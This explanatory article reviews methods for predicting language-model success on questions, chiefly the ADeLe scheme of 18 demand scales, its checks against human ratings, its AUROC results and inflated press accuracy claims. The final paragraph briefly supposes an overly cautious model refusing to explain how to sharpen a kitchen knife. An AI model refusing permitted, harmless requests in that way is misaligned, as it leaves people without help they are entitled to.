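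P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. When they are equal, the chance of success is 50%. The share of models that fail a question depends on which models are in the group. The Rasch model estimates ability and difficulty separately, so it can also give each model's probability of success.

They then showed Gemini 3.1 Pro sets of hard and easy questions and asked it to explain the difference. A second model marked which questions each explanation applied to, and the researchers kept the explanations that best predicted difficulty on a separate set. In logic puzzles, having to put at least five things in order was associated with an increase of about 1.4 in *b*, enough to lower a model's chance of answering correctly from 50% to about 20%. In school mathematics, the largest effect came from faulty official answers, which affected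 roughly 1% of questions. Rating a question's language would not reveal this source of difficulty.

Most of the explanations concerned steps that the solver had to carry out, not surface features such as length. When Cui and colleagues edited questions to add or remove one property while changing as little else as possible, the measured difficulty moved in the expected direction. The same kind of test could show whether vocabulary is what makes the Heartbleed question hard. If the question stayed just as hard in plainer wording, vocabulary would not be the cause.

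Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage (2026) give another reason not to rely on general measures of language. They compared signals of what people and models find difficult on a language-understanding dataset, and found that only task-specific signals agreed with one another, while general linguistic features varied largely independently. This fits the failure of readability on Epistemic Reasoning. It is also compatible with the good results on MMLU, because a forest trained on a single subject can learn what long or rare words indicate in that subject.

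Training a forest for each task has the advantage that differences in difficulty between tasks cannot inflate the score. Moros-Daval and colleagues made their predictions within one task at a time, so their 0.90 cannot have come from telling an easy task from a hard one. *Messier* (2026), a study of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps), reports a score of 0.484 for predicting difficulty from the text of an agent's instructions, but a baseline reached 0.465. After the researchers removed differences in difficulty between benchmarks, the score fell to 0.263 and the baseline to −0.081, so much of the apparent success had come from some benchmarks being harder than others.

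The most direct successor is *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), a larger team that included all three ECAI authors. They describe the ECAI method as similar to their own but say that it gave examples of each level without detailed rubrics for assigning them, had no scales for knowledge, and was tested in smaller experiments. They present their 18 scales as a way to scale up this kind of work, and they tested whether ratings on those scales could predict success on tasks the predictor had never seen.

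## General scales for predicting success on new tasks

Zhou and colleagues first posted the study in March 2025, and *Nature* published it in April 2026. Moros-Daval is the fifth of its 26 authors. Their method, ADeLe (AI evaluation with demand levels), rates questions and language models on the same 18 scales, so users can compare what a question requires with what a model can do.

The ECAI method used one random forest per task to forecast difficulty for a group of models. ADeLe instead uses one validity predictor per model. This predictor covers all tasks and estimates the model's chance of success on a given question.

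### Rating what a question requires

Each scale has a written rubric for rating questions. It defines the ability and describes six levels, from 0 (none required) to 5+ (very high), with three example questions for each. A question's rating is called its demand level. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. To make the scales comparable, the team aimed for level-3 questions that about one person in 100 could answer and level-5 questions that about one in 10,000 could. These proportions were a rule of thumb drawn partly from education statistics, not measurements of how people did on the questions.

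Zhou and colleagues publish the ratings for a medical question about a 58-year-old man:

| Scale | What it rates | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and scan | Finding specific elements in the material | 2 |
| Verbal comprehension | Understanding text | 3 |
| Verbal expression | Putting ideas into words | 1 |
| Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | Building new concepts from examples | 0 |
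| Identifying relevant information | Separating what helps from what does not | 2 |
| Critical thinking processes | Monitoring one's own thinking | 2 |
| Calibrating knowns and unknowns | Recognising the limits of one's knowledge | 1 |
| Mind modelling and social cognition | Working out what others believe or want | 0 |
| Logical reasoning | Applying rules to premises | 3 |
| Quantitative reasoning | Working with numbers | 2 |
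| Spatio-physical reasoning | Relating objects in space | 0 |
| Applied sciences | Knowledge of medicine, law, engineering and so on | 5 |
| Everyday knowledge | What most people in a society pick up | 0 |
| Formal sciences | Knowledge of mathematics, logic, computing | 2 |
| Natural sciences | Knowledge of physics, chemistry, biology | 4 |
| Social sciences and humanities | Knowledge of history, psychology, art | 0 |
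| Atypicality | How uncommon the task is | 3 |
| Volume | How long a competent person would need | 2 |

The team included atypicality because a model may have memorised a common question, and volume because a long task offers more chances for error even when each step is easy. Neither is an ability in the ordinary sense. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance of getting a question wrong by guessing, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

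GPT-4o rated 16,108 instances from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, using a separate prompt for each scale, which produced 289,944 demand levels. Each prompt contained the whole question, rather than a single sentence as in the ECAI study.

### Checking the ratings against people

The ECAI paper had reported no comparison with human ratings on its scales. This time five co-authors, including Moros-Daval, rated 900 instances, 50 for each scale. Three of them rated each instance independently. When their ratings differed by two levels or more, the group discussed the instance until they reached a consensus. They settled smaller differences by majority vote.

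The team measured agreement with an index that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when their ratings vary as much as random ones would. Researchers usually consider 0.7 good. Agreement among the human raters averaged 0.83 before their discussions, and agreement between GPT-4o and the ratings they settled on averaged 0.86. GPT-4o's lowest figure was 0.75, on knowledge of applied sciences. On that scale, people rated the question "What are the results of fertilization?" 0 and GPT-4o rated it 4, perhaps because they differed on whether it belonged to applied science.

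All five human raters were co-authors of the study, so the result doesn't show that outsiders would read the rubrics the same way. There is better evidence that the method doesn't depend on GPT-4o in particular. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues repeated the rating with DeepSeek-V3, another large language model, and obtained nearly the same agreement (0.83) and quality of prediction. A much smaller Llama model did somewhat worse on both.

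### From answers to an ability profile

The team then ran 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek on all the questions. To estimate a model's ability on one scale, the team kept only the questions on which no other demand was higher than the demand on that scale. It plotted the model's success rate at each level and fitted a falling logistic curve. The model's ability is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. A model's 18 abilities make up its ability profile.

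Llama-3.1-405B, for example, correctly answered 62% of the 3,785 questions dominated by natural science, and its ability on that scale was 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower its average to below 40%, but its success rate at each difficulty level would stay the same, and so would its ability. This stability is the main advantage of an ability over a benchmark score, which changes with the mix of questions.

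The profiles showed that knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Reasoning models such as o1 were stronger in logic and mathematics. They were also better at picking out relevant information and answering questions about other people's beliefs, although the study included only about 300 questions of the latter kind. The study didn't test any model both with and without reasoning training, so it can't isolate the effect of that training the way the 2024 *Nature* study isolated the effect of shaping up.

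### What benchmarks measure, and why studies of reasoning disagreed

Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) reports as one finding that current benchmarks "do not measure what they claim to measure". The figures behind this come from an essay promoting the method, in which the ADeLe Team lists, for 14 benchmarks, the abilities that the designers claimed to measure and those that the ratings revealed. The highest overlap was 40%, for the science benchmark SciBench, and nine benchmarks had none.

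A benchmark with an overlap of zero may still require some of the claimed ability. Zhou and colleagues also expect a benchmark to cover a range of levels, because a test of only medium-hard logic puzzles cannot separate two models that both solve such puzzles easily. Several benchmarks of reasoning about time failed because their range was too narrow. Others required too many other abilities. For example, a civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning was also considerably demanding on most of the other scales.

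The same analysis helps explain why some researchers concluded that language models can reason and others that they can't. One 14-billion-parameter reasoning model scored close to 100% on the school word problems in GSM8K, 61.8% on the easier half of an olympiad mathematics benchmark and 13.3% on the harder half. GSM8K questions have low reasoning demands, while those in the harder olympiad set are mostly at level 4. Researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model depending on which benchmark they used.

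The explanation is less conclusive for *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Shojaee and colleagues gave models puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi and found that success collapsed as the puzzles grew. Zhou and colleagues reply that adding discs mainly increases volume, while the reasoning demands stay moderate. But a critic could answer that following a procedure correctly for hundreds of moves is part of reasoning. The ratings can't settle this dispute because Zhou's team decided in advance which difficulties count as volume.

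### From the medical question to a prediction

The supplement includes a formula that predicts success directly from an ability profile. For each scale *i*, it uses the Rasch formula to calculate a chance of success pᵢ, with the model's ability on that scale as θ and the question's demand level as *b*. It then combines the 18 results with the chance of guessing correctly, *g*:

predicted success = [(p₁^r + … + p₁₈^r + g^r) ÷ 19]^(1/r)

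The number *r* determines how much a single weak point counts, and the team got its best results with *r* = 0.25.

Suppose a model has an ability of 4 on every scale. For the medical question, it gets 27% on applied science, where the demand is 5, and 50% on natural science. It gets 98% on each of the five scales where the question requires nothing. If guessing is impossible, the formula predicts a 66% chance of success.

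That is probably too optimistic. The formula averages the two abilities, but a model that lacks the medical knowledge will not make up for it by being good at spatial reasoning. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhou and colleagues use simpler reasoning and predict failure from a single demand far above the model's ability.

Their main predictor is a random forest that takes a question's 18 demand levels and its unguessability as inputs. It learns from the model's results on other questions how these combine to affect success. It could learn, for instance, that a model usually fails on level-5 medical questions no matter how simple the wording is. The random forest gives the best predictions without using the ability profile, which mainly explains a model's strengths and weaknesses.

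### How well the predictions hold up

The team compared this forest with two predictors that work from the question's text. One was a random forest that used word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words). The other was a small Llama model that the team fine-tuned (trained further) to predict success.

Two numbers measure the results. AUROC is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen question that the model got right than to one it got wrong. A predictor that cannot tell them apart scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual success rate, so lower is better. The table gives averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones:

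| Test | Measure | Demand levels | Embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | AUROC | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| | Calibration error | 0.011 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| New tasks | AUROC | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| | Calibration error | 0.022 | 0.047 | 0.075 |
| New benchmarks | AUROC | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |
| | Calibration error | 0.037 | 0.114 | 0.121 |

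On familiar tasks, the predictor based on demand levels was no better than the fine-tuned model at separating successes from failures, but its probabilities were more accurate. Once the questions had ratings, training it took four seconds on a laptop processor, compared with about 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned model. The formula based on ability profiles reached an AUROC of 0.757.

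The demand levels' advantage in AUROC appeared on new tasks and grew on new benchmarks, where embeddings did worse than chance. Its size varied by model. On new benchmarks, the demand levels scored 0.826 for GPT-4o, against 0.740 for the fine-tuned model. For o1, the most accurate model in the study, the scores were 0.710 and 0.704. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker results for strong models mainly to a shortage of very hard questions.

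When the team asked GPT-4o only to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5, that single rating gave an AUROC of about 0.70 on new benchmarks, slightly better than the fine-tuned model. The full set of 18 scales improved this by about 0.05, but much of the ability to predict results on unfamiliar material seems to come from a general sense of difficulty.

The test questions were also cleaner than those people ask in practice. The team started with 21,996 instances and removed about 27%, mostly because a language model had flagged them as ambiguous, subjective or wrongly marked, or because two automatic graders did not clearly agree on an answer. The team also left out benchmarks that GPT-4-level models had mostly mastered, so the results provide little evidence about failures on easy instances.

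### Where "around 90% accuracy" comes from

Universitat Politècnica de València quotes Martínez-Plumed as saying that the method predicts "with around 90% accuracy" whether a model will solve a new task. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B.

These figures are probably AUROC values. For those two models, the AUROC on familiar tasks was 0.882 and 0.870. But AUROC is not the percentage of correct predictions. Because o1 answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, always predicting "success" would be right 84.3% of the time but have an AUROC of 0.5.

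The press figures also appear to describe the easiest test for two of the most predictable models. On tasks that were actually new, the AUROC was 0.852 for GPT-4o and 0.810 on average. It would be more accurate to say that, on a new benchmark, the predictor ranks a success above a failure about three times out of four.

### Are these the right scales?

Zhou and colleagues chose the scales in advance, drawing on research in human psychology, animal cognition and AI. The usual alternative is factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying abilities that explain why some models do better than others across many tests. The ADeLe Team objects that the results depend on which models are tested. An ability that every model has, or that every model lacks, goes undetected because it explains no differences between them. Earlier studies of language models had disagreed, with one finding three underlying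 abilities and another only one.

This is a good reason to fix the scales beforehand, though it doesn't show that these 18 are the right ones. Six of the 19 numbers were enough to reach an AUROC of 0.742 on new benchmarks, almost the same as the full set. The ADeLe Team writes that the initial choice of scales is "not that relevant" if researchers then test how well the scales predict. The choice matters to some extent, since Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to classify learning goals, reached only 0.659 on familiar tasks. But accurate predictions alone can't show that "critical thinking processes" and "identifying relevant information" are separate abilities in a language model.

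### Stronger models, agents and propensities

The newest of the 15 models date from around the start of 2025, so their profiles don't show what the models of late 2026 can do. Anyone can profile a newer model by running it on the same questions, or on a reduced set of 6,179 that gives similar results, but the questions may be too easy. Even in the original study, the best models succeeded fairly often at level 5, and some abilities were estimated above 5. Those estimates rely on an assumption that success falls to zero at level 20, which the team gave half of the total weight when fitting each curve.

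Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric to divide questions rated 5+ into levels from 5 to 10+. Old ratings would remain valid, and a model's ability could rise without changing the meaning of the lower levels. Someone would still have to find or write enough questions at the new levels. Human raters may also struggle to judge them, since some of the disagreements in the original check arose because the questions were beyond the raters' expertise.

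The method would be harder to apply to agents. The team used only questions with an objectively correct answer and excluded tasks that required long texts or had several valid solutions. An agent that spends hours on a software project takes many actions, and each one changes what it has to do next. It may correct an early mistake or build on it. A demand level assigned before the agent starts can't reflect these changes.

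Researchers already predict software agents' success from how long a task takes an expert, a measure that resembles the volume scale. The ADeLe Team argues that one dimension is not enough. In its data, a predictor that used only volume, atypicality and unguessability scored 0.644 on new benchmarks, compared with 0.747 for the full set of scales. Those benchmarks consisted of test questions, so the comparison does not show how much the other scales would improve predictions for tasks that take hours or days.

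In its essay, the ADeLe Team invites other researchers to help develop versions for newer systems, including scales for propensities, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. In *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a co-author of the study calls this extension particularly exciting because it could help researchers test whether AI systems are aligned with human intentions and remain under human control.

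Propensities such as caution would need a different kind of scale. More logical ability is never worse than less, so it makes sense to measure it by the level at which success falls to 50%. But a model with too little caution may help with something dangerous, and one with too much may refuse to explain how to sharpen a kitchen knife. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the extremes of propensity scales are often bad and that the scales may need recalibrating.
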